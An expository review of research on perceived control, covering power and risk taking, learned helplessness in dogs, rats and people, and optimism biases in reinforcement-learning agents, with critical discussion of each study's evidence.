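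*Power, optimism, and risk taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) linked power to risk in five studies. People who generally felt more powerful saw risks more optimistically, as did people primed to feel powerful. Primed participants were also more inclined to have unprotected sex. In a face-to-face negotiation, people who felt more powerful revealed more about their own interests, which is risky because the other side can exploit the information. The effects were weaker when the powerful person felt responsible.

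In Anderson and Galinsky's studies, power led people to take more risk by making them more optimistic about the risks, not by raising their self-efficacy. This can be reconciled with the emphasis on control in the work of Fast and colleagues, who measured beliefs about influence over outcomes, whereas self-efficacy concerns one's own performance. A manager may have no special faith in her negotiating skill and still feel that things will go her way. The two sets of findings could therefore form a single chain, in which power makes people feel more in control, which makes them more optimistic, which leads them to take more risk.

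The experiments show causation only for the first link in that chain. They manipulated power, so they can show that it changed what people believed. They didn't separately manipulate those beliefs, so the evidence for the later links is correlational. If power independently made people more optimistic about their influence and about danger, the two kinds of optimism would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

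### Does the sense of control make people want power?

Both of those papers study how power affects people who already have it. To learn whether perceived control leads people to seek power, researchers have to offer them power and see who wants it.

*Illusion of control and the pursuit of authority* (Sloof and von Siemens, 2017) measured how much people would pay for the right to make a decision they had no information about. In their 2014 working paper, the decision was between two tasks that required real effort. Participants also estimated their chance of getting the outcome they preferred if they decided themselves and if another participant decided for them. Those who thought that deciding would improve their chances paid more for the right to decide.

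A simple formula gives the most that authority should be worth to someone who cares only about the result:

value of authority = (chance if I decide − chance if someone else decides) × how much more I value the preferred outcome

Suppose a woman would pay $4 to get one task instead of the other, and she has a 50% chance of getting it whoever decides. The authority to decide is then worth nothing to her. But if she thinks deciding herself would raise her chance to 60%, she should pay up to 40 cents for it. She may also pay because she likes making decisions, as the people who bet on themselves in Owens and colleagues' experiment seemed to, but this would not explain why people with inflated beliefs paid more.

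Of these experiments, Sloof and von Siemens's comes closest to showing that overestimated control leads to power-seeking, but it falls short for two reasons. It measured people's beliefs but didn't manipulate them, so people who wanted to decide may have convinced themselves that deciding would help. The right to pick one's own task is also a very modest kind of power, which a person could want without any interest in ruling others.

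Together with the work of Fast and colleagues, the result suggests a possible feedback loop. A promotion might make a manager overestimate her control, and she might then overvalue the next promotion because she thinks her decisions will make more difference than they will. Some evidence supports each half of the loop, but none of these experiments followed the same people through both halves.

### Taking risks after losing control

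The opposite may also be true, with people taking risks or seeking power when they feel they have lost control. In *The Power of Personal Control in Financial Decisions Under Risk*, Kent (2024) argues that feeling a loss of control leads people to take risks, using evidence from a lockdown, a survey and an experiment.

In 2021 the Australian state of New South Wales put some areas under a three-month COVID-19 lockdown. Kent compared spending on gambling machines in 91 local areas before and after the lockdown. Bets rose by 4.8% in the areas that had stayed open, 8% in those that had locked down, and almost 10% in those under the strictest rules, which included a curfew. Kent attributes the difference to residents' loss of control over their lives, but many may simply have missed gambling after stay-at-home orders kept them from the machines for three months. Kent shows that general household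 spending had returned to normal by December, but those figures cover whole states and can't rule out pent-up demand for gambling in particular.

The survey followed about 3,800 Australians. How much control people felt they had didn't predict their gambling, and neither did the change in it over four years. But people whose sense of control had fallen substantially spent about $27 more a month on gambling than others, after Kent adjusted for income, age and several other factors. The survey measured gambling in 2015, the same year it measured control for the second time, so some of these people may have felt less in control because they had been losing money.

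Kent's experiment avoids that problem. Participants, 273 in all, had 15 seconds to solve each of ten anagrams. One group got easy anagrams and solved 8.2 on average, while two groups got very hard ones and solved about 1.3. Everyone could then put up to $10 into a gamble with a one-in-three chance of earning three times the stake. Kent concluded that the hard anagrams raised investment by about $1.

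The simple averages differ by much less than $1. The group with easy anagrams invested $6.02, while the two groups with hard anagrams invested $6.38 and $5.83, so failure went with slightly more risk in one case and slightly less in the other. The $1 effect comes from a regression that controls for how much people had invested before the anagrams, so it depends partly on how the groups happened to differ at the start. Kent also excluded ten people in the hard groups who thought they had done well. Excluding people because of how they reacted to the treatment can make groups less comparable, even if they were randomly assigned.

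If the effect is real, it needs a different explanation from the one for the venture. A person who thinks she has less control should value the venture less, because its success depends partly on her effort, but she should value an announced lottery the same, because its outcome doesn't. Kent proposes that losing control lowers activity in the brain's dopamine system, which responds to the anticipation of reward, and that uncertain rewards then become more attractive because they stimulate it. On this account, people gamble more after losing control because they want the gamble more, even if they know exactly how little they can influence it.

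### Power as a way to regain control

*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers et al., 2016) reports nine studies of why people want power. People who experienced power as autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence, wanted more of it, but experiencing power as influence over others did not predict wanting it. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

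This suggests that a clerk who resents having every decision checked may want a promotion mainly to escape the checking. If she is allowed to make her own decisions in her current job, she may lose interest in the promotion. She also doesn't have to misjudge her control to want power, since she may be right that her boss decides everything.

This is consistent with Sloof and von Siemens, whose participants wanted authority more when they believed in their own control, because the two results are about different beliefs. Authority appeals to people who think it would add to their control. Someone who overestimates what she would achieve by deciding therefore has an inflated reason to seek it, but if she overestimates how much control she has now, she has less reason to, because she thinks there is less to gain. So knowing that someone overestimates her control isn't enough to predict whether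 she will seek power.

### How well do these findings replicate?

*Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) helped popularize the idea that people who feel they have lost control compensate by trying to find order elsewhere. In six experiments, people who lacked control were more likely to see images in random noise, find false correlations in stock market information, perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions.

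Later research found little support for this idea. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (Van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments that threatened people's sense of control. Three measured magical thinking, two the tendency to detect other agents, and two belief in conspiracies and in the paranormal. None found an effect, and a Bayesian analysis supported the hypothesis that there was none. Van Elk and Lodder also reanalysed the earlier literature and found strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out negative ones. The effect that remained was relatively small.

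A related theory holds that feeling powerless strengthens people's belief in a controlling God. *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs* describes a direct replication of the original experiment, in which 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States took part. Threatening people's sense of personal control did not strengthen that belief.

Experiments often threaten people's sense of control by having them recall an event from their own lives. Van Elk and Lodder doubt that this changes how much control people feel. If they are right, participants may never have felt any loss of control, so the null results don't show that people fail to compensate when they do lose it. But the results still remove much of the laboratory support for the theory, because the earlier positive findings relied on this kind of manipulation.

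This should also make us more cautious about research on power, which often uses priming. Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that people primed to feel powerful played golf and darts better. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found that power may have little or no effect on motor performance. This doesn't refute Fast and colleagues, who measured beliefs rather than motor performance and got the same result when they assigned people to be managers. But it's a reason to give more weight to experiments that assign roles than to those that use priming.

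### Which causal links are well supported?

The best-supported causal finding is that people bet more when they know that a choice gives them real control over the odds. Studies haven't reliably shown that illusory control has the same effect, largely because the illusion is hard to create in experiments. The correlation between illusory control and problem gambling is well established, but it could arise because heavy gambling encourages the illusion.

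There is moderate evidence that power makes people feel more in control than they are, and it would be stronger if other teams had repeated the experiments with assigned roles. It is much less certain that feeling in control makes people seek power, because the evidence comes mainly from one experiment that measured beliefs without changing them. The evidence that losing control makes people take more risks is even weaker. Settling these questions would require setting each person's perceived control to a chosen level without changing anything else about them, which nobody has done reliably with people.

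## Why do people and animals stop trying after losing control?

After experimenters expose people or animals to events they can't control, the subjects often fail to try in a new situation where trying would work. This is called learned helplessness.

According to *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023), two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania found by accident that dogs given electric shocks in one apparatus later failed to escape shocks in another. Overmier and Seligman (1967) showed that inescapable shocks alone were enough to cause this, with schedules ranging from 64 five-second shocks to 640 half-second shocks. The dogs might have given up because the shocks hurt them, or because they could do nothing about the shocks.

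### Three groups of dogs

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated these possibilities using 24 dogs in three groups of eight. Dogs in two of the groups were each strapped into a hammock, with a panel on either side of the head, and received 64 shocks about 90 seconds apart in one session. Dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel. For dogs in the yoked group, the panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the same shock had lasted on average in the escape group. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

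The next day, every dog went into a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it started. If the dog hadn't jumped within a minute, the trial ended.

| Group | Shocks in the hammock | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
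|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Could end them | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | Could not end them | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | None | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape and yoked groups received the same number of shocks, with the same strength and total duration, so pain can't explain the difference between them. Comparing both groups with the dogs without shocks shows whether the yoked dogs were unusually bad at escaping or the escape group was unusually good.

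Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group because the dogs never learned to use the panels. This is a small flaw in the comparison, since it may have removed slow learners from that group only. But even if both dogs had failed in the shuttle box, the escape group would have had two failures among ten dogs, compared with six among the eight dogs that could not control the shocks.

Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that a shock was just as likely to end whether or not they did anything (ΔP = 0). A dog that expects nothing from jumping has less reason to jump. The earlier learning could also stop it from connecting a jump with the relief that follows, which would explain why some yoked dogs jumped to safety once or twice and then went back to enduring the shocks.

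The order of experiences also mattered. In a second experiment, nine dogs practised escaping in the shuttle box before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. While in the hammock, they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without the practice did, and they later escaped normally. The researchers called this protective effect immunization. Dogs whose first shocks in the shuttle box had been inescapable did not show it.

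Hiroto (1974) found that people, too, were worse at escaping a noise after being unable to stop an earlier one. Telling people that the task was a matter of chance had a similar effect, which suggests that believing they lack control can make people try less even if they haven't experienced losing it. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that inescapable noise and insoluble problems each made people worse at both escaping noise and solving anagrams, so the effect carried over between tasks with little in common.

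### Do animals learn helplessness or control?

The original theory couldn't explain why the effect was so brief. If 48 hours passed between the shocks in the hammock and the test in the shuttle box, the dogs escaped normally. A dog that had learned its actions were useless shouldn't have forgotten it in two days.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) summarises their new view that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events, and that what animals learn is that they can control such events. On this account, the shocks made the yoked dogs passive without any learning, and would have made the escape group passive too if those dogs hadn't learned that they had control.

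Both theories predict the results in the table, so the case for the revision rests on later experiments with rats, which Baratta and colleagues review. The rats receive shocks to the tail, and some can end them by turning a wheel while their yoked partners cannot. Inescapable shocks strongly activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem that sends serotonin to areas involved in fear and escape. The signals that excite this region are equally strong whether or not the rat has control, but when it does, the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, sends a signal that reduces the region's activity.

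To test this, researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex in rats during escapable shocks. The rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual but later behaved as if the shocks had been inescapable. When researchers activated the prefrontal cortex during inescapable shocks, rats later escaped well. So the protection comes from the brain activity that normally registers control, rather than from control itself.

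The revised theory also explains why the passivity lasts a few days. Inescapable shocks leave the serotonin cells oversensitive for about that long.

Female rats turned the wheel as well as males did, but having control didn't protect them. Baratta and colleagues found that the females relied on a brain system for habits, which doesn't track whether an action causes its result. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females relied more on the system that does track this, and having control then protected them. An animal can therefore control an outcome without registering that it does.

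If the revision is right, passivity is poor evidence of what an animal believes, since shocks may make a rat freeze even if it has formed no estimate of its control. But whether animals learn helplessness is still an open question. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that the evidence isn't sufficient to rule this out, and Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) still describe helplessness as learned in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*. The rat experiments make a strong case that control actively protects, at least in males. They don't rule out that animals also learn that they lack control, and the effect of Hiroto's instructions suggests that people can give up because of a belief.

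### How to detect control

On either theory, the learner has to find out whether its actions matter. In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022) propose that people do this with the comparison Raab and colleagues used to define controllability. An "actor" model predicts the next state from the current state and the person's action, and a "spectator" model predicts it from the current state alone.

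After each step, the learner updates a running estimate of its influence, Ω:

$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega + \alpha\,[\,p(s' \mid s, a) - p(s' \mid s) - \Omega\,]$$

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the actor model's probability for the state that followed, p(s′ | s) is the spectator model's probability for the same state, and α sets how fast the estimate changes.

Suppose there are three possible states, and each of three actions leads to a different one 90% of the time. If the learner picks actions at random, the actor model gives the usual result a probability of 0.9, but the spectator model gives it only about 0.33. The difference is 0.57, so Ω rises. If the next state depends only on the current one, both models will eventually give the usual result a probability of 0.9, and Ω will fall towards zero. When Ω rises above a threshold, the learner starts to rely mainly on the actor model.

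Ligneul and colleagues tested this with a game in which the states were three shapes and the actions were three colours. The next shape depended on either the chosen colour or the current shape, and the rule changed without warning. Occasionally, participants predicted which shape would follow one colour and then which would follow another. Giving the same answer twice implied they thought the colour made no difference. Among 50 participants, the model that compared actor and spectator predicted these implied beliefs correctly 72.1% of the time, versus 66.5% for a model with only the actor.

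The game had no rewards, so it measured beliefs about control separately from any interest in winning, which made it useful for studying helplessness. In another experiment, 54 people received mild electric shocks before they played. Half could learn to avoid some shocks by pressing the right one of six buttons. Each person in the second group got the same shocks as someone in the first, whatever they did. The second group then needed a higher Ω before they treated the game as controllable. Their predictions of the shapes weren't significantly less accurate, so they probably hadn't just lost interest.

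They also gave the same answer for both colours more often, as people who doubt their control should, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test). The experiment had no group without shocks, so the inescapable shocks may have made people more sceptical about their control, as the 1967 theory implies, or the escapable shocks may have made the others less sceptical, as the revision suggests.

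### What an agent does when its actions seem useless

An agent that doubts its control still has to do something. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that it falls back on automatic reactions. In their model, a simple predictor learns how often each cue comes with a reward, and a more complex one learns this separately for each action. The agent keeps track of which predictor does better. After each trial, the logarithm of the odds that the situation is uncontrollable changes by

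$$\Delta L = r \ln\frac{\theta_s}{\theta_{sa}} + (1 - r)\ln\frac{1 - \theta_s}{1 - \theta_{sa}}$$

where r is 1 if a reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't, θ_s is the chance of reward according to the cue-based predictor, and θ_sa is the chance according to the action-based one.

For example, suppose the cue-based predictor puts the chance of a reward at 50%, and the action-based predictor puts it at 75% after a press. Each reward after a press multiplies the odds that rewards are uncontrollable by two thirds, and each missing reward doubles those odds. If 75% of presses are in fact rewarded, four typical presses (three rewarded and one not) will multiply the odds by 0.59. If only half are rewarded, four typical presses will multiply the odds by 1.78.

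The action-based predictor also starts at a disadvantage, because it has more to learn. Imagine a cue that is followed by a reward 80% of the time, whatever the agent does. After many presses, the cue-based predictor gives a reward a probability of 0.8. The first time the agent doesn't press, the action-based predictor has no data for that action and may still give a probability of 0.5. If a reward arrives, the odds that the agent lacks control rise by a factor of 1.6 (0.8/0.5). An agent with little experience may therefore be right to doubt its control. This is a statistical reason why animals might have to learn that they have control, rather than learn that they lack it.

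Dorfman and Gershman ran two experiments, with 185 and 129 people. Participants saw coloured shapes and chose whether to press a key. For one shape, pressing earned a reward 75% of the time, and for another, not pressing did. A third shape changed how much control people had overall. In the low-control condition, it gave a reward half the time, and in the high-control condition, pressing the key for it earned a reward 80% of the time.

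People are generally better at learning to press for a reward than at learning to hold back for one. In both experiments, this bias was larger when control was low. The differences were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant. The researchers excluded about three in ten participants for inaccuracy.

In these experiments, low control led people to press when they should have held back, which is the opposite of helplessness. In the model, the response depends on the kind of cue. A promise of reward triggers approach, while a threat tends to trigger freezing or holding back. Dorfman and Gershman expect low control to make people more passive when they face punishment, but they tested only rewards. If they are right, loss of control makes an agent respond more automatically, and whether it becomes more passive depends on whether it faces reward or punishment.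 This might also help explain Kent's report that some people seem to gamble more after losing control, since slot machines have many cues that promise rewards.

### Carrying a belief into a new place

A dog that has never tried to jump in a shuttle box has no direct evidence that jumping there is useless. A theory that explains the dog's passivity by a belief must also explain why the dog carries that belief over from the hammock. Huys and Dayan (2009) built prior beliefs about control into a learning model. *Learned helplessness and generalization* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) also treated helplessness as generalisation from experience.

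A simple calculation shows how such a prior might work. Suppose an animal starts with no idea how common controllable situations are, and regards every proportion as equally likely. If c of the n situations it has met were controllable, then

P(next situation is controllable) = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any experience this probability is 1/2. If a yoked dog treats the hammock as a single situation, the probability falls only to 1/3, which seems too small a drop to explain why the dog would sit through a minute of shocks. If the dog treats each of its 64 shocks as a separate situation, the probability falls to 1/66. So a rational learner could become very pessimistic after one bad session, but only if it generalised very broadly.

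The same formula roughly accounts for immunization. A dog that gets ten escapable shocks and then 64 inescapable ones would estimate its chance of control at 11/76, or 14%, almost ten times the 1/66 it would estimate after the inescapable shocks alone. But the formula doesn't explain why the pessimism fades after two days.

Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, simulate an animal that keeps two estimates of its control. The first is specific to a cue and measures how much better the best action is than the worst. The second is a general estimate that moves a little towards the specific one after every trial, whatever the cue. A run of uncontrollable shocks lowers the general estimate, which makes the animal less likely to plan and more likely to freeze when it meets a new cue.

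Low perceived control can also make an agent plan less. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) presents a model in which planning is worth more effort when an agent believes it has more control. Working out the best move is no use if all moves lead to the same place. When the agent in the model believed it had little control, its choices reproduced a pattern found in patients with major depression, who are less likely than others to repeat a choice that was rewarded or to avoid one that led to a loss.

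### Do people give up because rewards are rare?

All of these accounts assume that the learner gives up because it estimates that its control is low, or fails to detect any. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, point out that taking away control usually makes rewards for trying less frequent and smaller on average. They give the example of a bachelor who stops dating after many disappointments. He may think that his efforts make no difference, or that, on average, dating isn't worth the effort. Or he may just remember that most of his dates went badly.

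To tell these explanations apart, they gave 120 students 100 turns each on a grid of 120 keys. Trying a new key took away one point and had a 10%, 20% or 100% chance of winning 11 points, depending on the group. Pressing a key again didn't change the score. Trying a new key therefore gained points on average in every group.

Half of the students played this game throughout. The others were yoked to a partner in that group for the first 50 turns and received the 11 points whenever the partner had won them. They still lost a point for each new key they tried, so their best strategy was to stop trying new ones. After 50 turns they gained control without being told.

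| Chance that a new key wins | Students with control throughout | Yoked students after gaining control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fell from about 70% new keys to about 40% | Also ended at about 40% |
| 20% | Stayed at about 70% | Stayed at about 40% |
| 100% | Explored as much as the yoked students in the second half | Recovered immediately |

The usual pattern of helplessness appeared only when 20% of new keys won. When 10% won, even students who had always been in control gave up. When every new key won, losing control did no lasting harm.

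Teodorescu and Erev explain this by suggesting that people decide whether to try again by recalling a few past attempts. Someone who recalls three will remember no successes 73% of the time if the success rate is 10%, and 51% of the time if it is 20%. If it is 100%, she will always remember three successes. Being yoked also made success rarer. If a partner tried new keys on 70% of turns and won on 20% of those, the partner would win on 14% of turns, and the yoked student's attempts would seem to succeed at that same rate.

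Teodorescu and Erev also measured perceived control by asking for ratings and having students predict the results of another player's choices. The ratings didn't differ significantly between yoked students and the others. The predictions differed only when every new key won, and in that condition nobody became helpless. The researchers concluded that helplessness was unrelated to perceived control.

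That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The students rated their control only after finishing both tasks, and each condition had just 20 students. Ratings rose from the first half to the second even among students whose control hadn't changed, so they may be a poor measure of what students believed while choosing.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against the average-reward explanation than it appears. When 10% of new keys won, trying one gained only 0.1 points on average. After 50 attempts, about 43% of people would have lost points overall through bad luck. They might have given up because their own average was negative, even if they weren't especially sensitive to how often they won.

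Still, some older results fit the idea that helplessness depends on how hard it is to succeed. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), inescapable shocks didn't interfere with later escape when rats had to press a bar once or twice, but did when they had to press it three times. When rats had to jump up to escape, even those that had received no shocks failed, so helplessness appeared only when the task was moderately difficult. But control also mattered in the same experiments, because rats that had learned to escape earlier shocks did not become passive, while yoked rats, which received the same shocks but couldn't stop them, did.

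Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, varied control and reward separately. They had 93 people watch three sliders, X, Y and Z, which pushed and pulled on each other through hidden causal links. Participants could move X or Y, and tried to keep Z inside a target region. They lost one point for each move and earned five for each time step with Z in the region. The experiment used six patterns of links, with a new one in each round.

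Half of the participants had little control in the three training rounds, because the links were weak and erratic and the sliders also moved a lot at random. In the three test rounds, everyone had equally high control. To vary how often people succeeded, Hew and Bramley made the target twice as wide throughout for half of each group.

People who had little control earlier made about 4.6 fewer moves in the test rounds. Target width made no significant difference, although the estimate is uncertain enough that an effect of about four moves is possible. People with narrow targets were better at identifying a causal link, perhaps because they couldn't rely on luck. But how well people identified links didn't predict how often they moved the sliders.

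This seems to contradict Teodorescu and Erev, but the manipulation of control changed the frequency of reward as well. From Hew and Bramley's counts of moves in training, one can work out how often a move was followed by a reward:

| Training condition | Wide target | Narrow target |
|---|---|---|
| High control | 28% | 17% |
| Low control | 10% | 5% |

Trying paid off about three times as often for people with high control, so more frequent rewards could still explain some of their greater persistence. They probably don't explain all of it, since a wide target also made rewards much more common but had no clear effect on how much people tried. The low-control condition also combined weak links with random movement, so the experiment can't show which of these made people try less.

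Across the experiments, people's reports of how much control they had were poor predictors of whether they would give up. Hew and Bramley's participants reported slightly more control if they had been given high control or a wide target, but adding these reports and several other measures to the statistical model didn't improve its predictions of how often people would act. Either such beliefs matter less than they do in the original theory, or people act on estimates of control that they can't report accurately.

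### Why underestimated control lasts

An agent that underestimates its control may never act, and then it gets no evidence that it is wrong, whereas an agent that overestimates its control will usually act and see how often it fails.

The venture from the first section shows the difference. It succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8k and pays 4, while the safe option pays 1. Suppose one agent has no control (k = 0) but believes that k is 0.5. It takes the venture, expecting to succeed 60% of the time, but succeeds only 20% of the time. If two of its first ten attempts succeed, the evidence will favour k = 0 over k = 0.5 by 28 to 1. By then, it will have lost an average of only 0.2 per round compared with playing safe.

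Now suppose another agent has a true k of 0.5 but believes that k is 0.05. It values the venture at 0.96, so it takes the safe option. It loses 1.4 per round on average, and after a thousand rounds it will know no more about k than it did at the start. (The optimist learns from its failures because it knows how often luck alone succeeds. If it didn't, it might credit itself with lucky successes, like the people who kept pressing a useless button.)

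Ligneul and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because Ω stays at zero if an agent always does the same thing in a given state, however much control it has. People who had received inescapable shocks also needed a higher Ω to be convinced that they had control, so a helpless person may need more evidence than others despite collecting less.

The problem gets worse when passivity leads to punishment. In one of Rigoli and colleagues' simulations, pulling a chain prevented a shock 20% of the time and freezing never did. The simulated rat expected more and more punishment and began to freeze. Freezing brought more shocks, which strengthened its tendency to freeze.

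The clearest evidence that inaction preserves helplessness comes from Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*. They tested four yoked dogs from the 1967 experiment that had failed to escape in the shuttle box, both initially and a week later. The researchers removed most of the barrier and called to each dog from the safe side. One dog began to cross by itself. The other three didn't move, so the researchers dragged them across on leashes during each trial. These dogs started crossing unaided after 20, 35 and 50 forced crossings. Afterwards, all four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every trial, even with the barrier back at shoulder height.

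There was no untreated group, but the dogs had sat through almost every shock before the treatment, so all four probably didn't recover by chance. The number of crossings is harder to explain by a prior belief alone. If each crossing doubled a dog's estimate of the odds that crossing worked, a dog that started at 1 in 66 would reach even odds after about six crossings. The dogs may have learned less from being dragged than from moving by themselves, or fear may have kept them still after they had begun to learn.

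The timing of helplessness in dogs suggests the same thing. Dogs that rested for 48 hours after inescapable shocks escaped normally, but five of the six that had failed to escape in the shuttle box after one day failed on every trial a week later. Sitting through shocks they could have escaped may have made their helplessness last. But these dogs had also received more shocks than the rested dogs, and they may have been unusually prone to helplessness, because the researchers retested only dogs that had already failed.

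People too can recover when a new situation gives them control. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), participants who had repeatedly faced an unpleasant sound they couldn't control made less effort to avoid a new threat. When they later faced another threat they could control, they began to avoid it again.

How easily an agent overcomes its pessimism depends on how much it can learn from one attempt. In Teodorescu and Erev's game, when every new key won, a yoked student who tried one new key after gaining control saw immediately that trying worked. When only 20% of new keys won, she would have needed to try 11 for a 90% chance of at least one win.

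## What does a learning agent do when it overestimates its control?

The optimist in the previous section, which believed that k was 0.5 when it was really 0, needed only about ten attempts at the venture to discover its mistake. It could learn from failure because it treated its control as an estimate to revise. But an agent can also overestimate its control in the way it turns outcomes into values. Failures may then not correct it, and it can keep losing even when it knows the odds exactly.

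### Three ways to value a gamble

In *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, Broekens and Baarslag (2014) built this kind of error into simulated agents. Each agent moved around a small T-shaped maze with option A at one end of the crossbar and option B at the other. Option A always gave a reward of 0.2. Option B gave −0.2 with probability 0.9 and 0.8 with probability 0.1, an average of −0.1. Each agent had 5,000 moves in total and restarted from a random square after reaching either option. Each condition had 5,000 agents.

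All the agents kept track of which results followed which actions, and how often. They differed in how they used this record to work out the value of a square. Realistic agents averaged over both their own actions and the results:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Here π(a | s) is how often the agent has actually chosen each action in that square. Agents that assumed action control expected to take the best action every time, as in the Bellman equation from the first section:

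$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Agents that assumed outcome control took the best result as well:

$$V(s) = \max_{a,\,s'}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

This last rule doesn't include transition probabilities, so it gives full weight to any result the agent has seen, however rare.

An agent that takes the gamble, option B, has no further action to choose, so assuming action control doesn't change what the gamble is worth. B is worth −0.1 to both the realistic agent and the action-control agent, and A is the better choice. To the outcome-control agent, B is worth 0.8, four times as much as A. In the simulations, only the outcome-control agents became gamblers.

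Further losses couldn't stop the agents from gambling, because the best result of B remains 0.8 however often the agent loses. Broekens and Baarslag also tracked how much punishment each agent expected, which they call fear, and found that it rose over time in the gambling agents. These agents recorded their losses, but the rule that set their values didn't use those records.

Overestimating control doesn't always harm an agent's performance. In a maze without chance, all three kinds of agent ended up behaving the same way. In another task, Broekens and Baarslag made every agent move at random, so assumptions about control couldn't affect the rewards. Early on, the agents that assumed control had more positive prediction errors and fewer negative ones. Broekens and Baarslag interpret this as more joy and less distress. They suggest that an illusion of control might help people cope in the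 same way, but this depends on whether a prediction error in a program is a good model of an emotion.

### Why the first win matters

The outcome-control agents started gambling at different times. An agent chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(10 × value), so it sometimes tried options that looked worse. Suppose it chooses directly between A and B and has lost on B once. The best result it has seen from B is −0.2, compared with 0.2 from A, so it will pick B in about 1.8% of choices. Only a tenth of those will win, so its first win will take more than 500 choices on average. After that, it will pick B more than 99% of the time. This fits the simulation, in which average reward declined gradually as more agents started gambling.

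In a high-stakes version, B gave a reward of −2 with probability 0.9 and 17 with probability 0.1. The average was still −0.1, but now most agents almost never chose B, while a small group chose it more than 900 times each. Broekens and Baarslag found that only agents that won the first time they tried B went on to choose it this often.

This is because, by the same arithmetic, an agent that lost 2 points on its first try would return to B about once in 3.6 billion choices, which in practice means never. All these agents overestimated their control equally, but most looked cautious, so an observer who judged them by their behaviour alone would have got most of them wrong.

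Broekens and Baarslag also tested a milder error than ignoring probabilities altogether. These agents multiplied the probability of each result by exp(V), which makes good results seem more likely. If the products are rescaled to add up to 1, the apparent chance of winning the original gamble rises from 10% to 23%. B is then worth 0.03, still less than A, and these agents did not take up gambling. But they did slowly take up a gamble with the same average payoff and a larger, rarer prize. So whether a moderate overestimate does harm can depend on the payoffs.

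The simulations show what follows from each rule, but they used no human data, so they can't test whether human gamblers value bets this way.

### The cost of expecting to act well

Broekens and Baarslag call action control the "healthy" kind of optimism, and it did no harm in their gamble. It can do harm in cliff walking, a standard exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent has to cross a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the edge between them. As *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) describes it, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. A fall also sends it back to the start. To keep exploring, the agent makes a random move on a small fraction of its steps.

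Two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, behave differently here. Both learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After every step, both move this estimate a little way towards a target. The Q-learning target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and the SARSA target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if it is random. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so it assumes action control.

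A Q-learning agent learns to walk along the edge of a cliff. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that this route is best if every later action is also the best one. A SARSA agent allows for its own random moves and learns to keep a safe distance. *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the usual result in its 2019 test of both algorithms. The Q-learning agent found the shortest path but sometimes fell, while the SARSA agent took more steps and collected more reward during learning.

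As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of moves are random, and a random move is equally likely to go in each of four directions. An agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. If the cliff is ten squares long, the chance of at least one fall is about 22%, and the average loss is about 22 points. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two steps, and the agent then falls only if it makes two bad moves in a row.

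The Q-learning agent is wrong only while it keeps making random moves. Designers often switch these moves off after training, and then the edge really is the best route. Whether the agent overestimates its control therefore depends on how it will behave later, which may be up to its designers. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) notes, however, that designers commonly leave the random moves on so that the agent continues to explore.

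Q-learning can overvalue its options even if the agent never makes a random move, because taking the best action also requires knowing which one it is. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate will be 1 in three cases out of four and -1 in the other, so the agent will expect to gain 0.5 on average from a choice that makes no difference.

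Researchers call this maximization bias. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) found higher value estimates for Q-learning, as expected, in tests that included cliff walking. Double Q-learning, a common remedy, chooses the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, but it severely underestimated the values in these tests.

### Reasoning backwards from success

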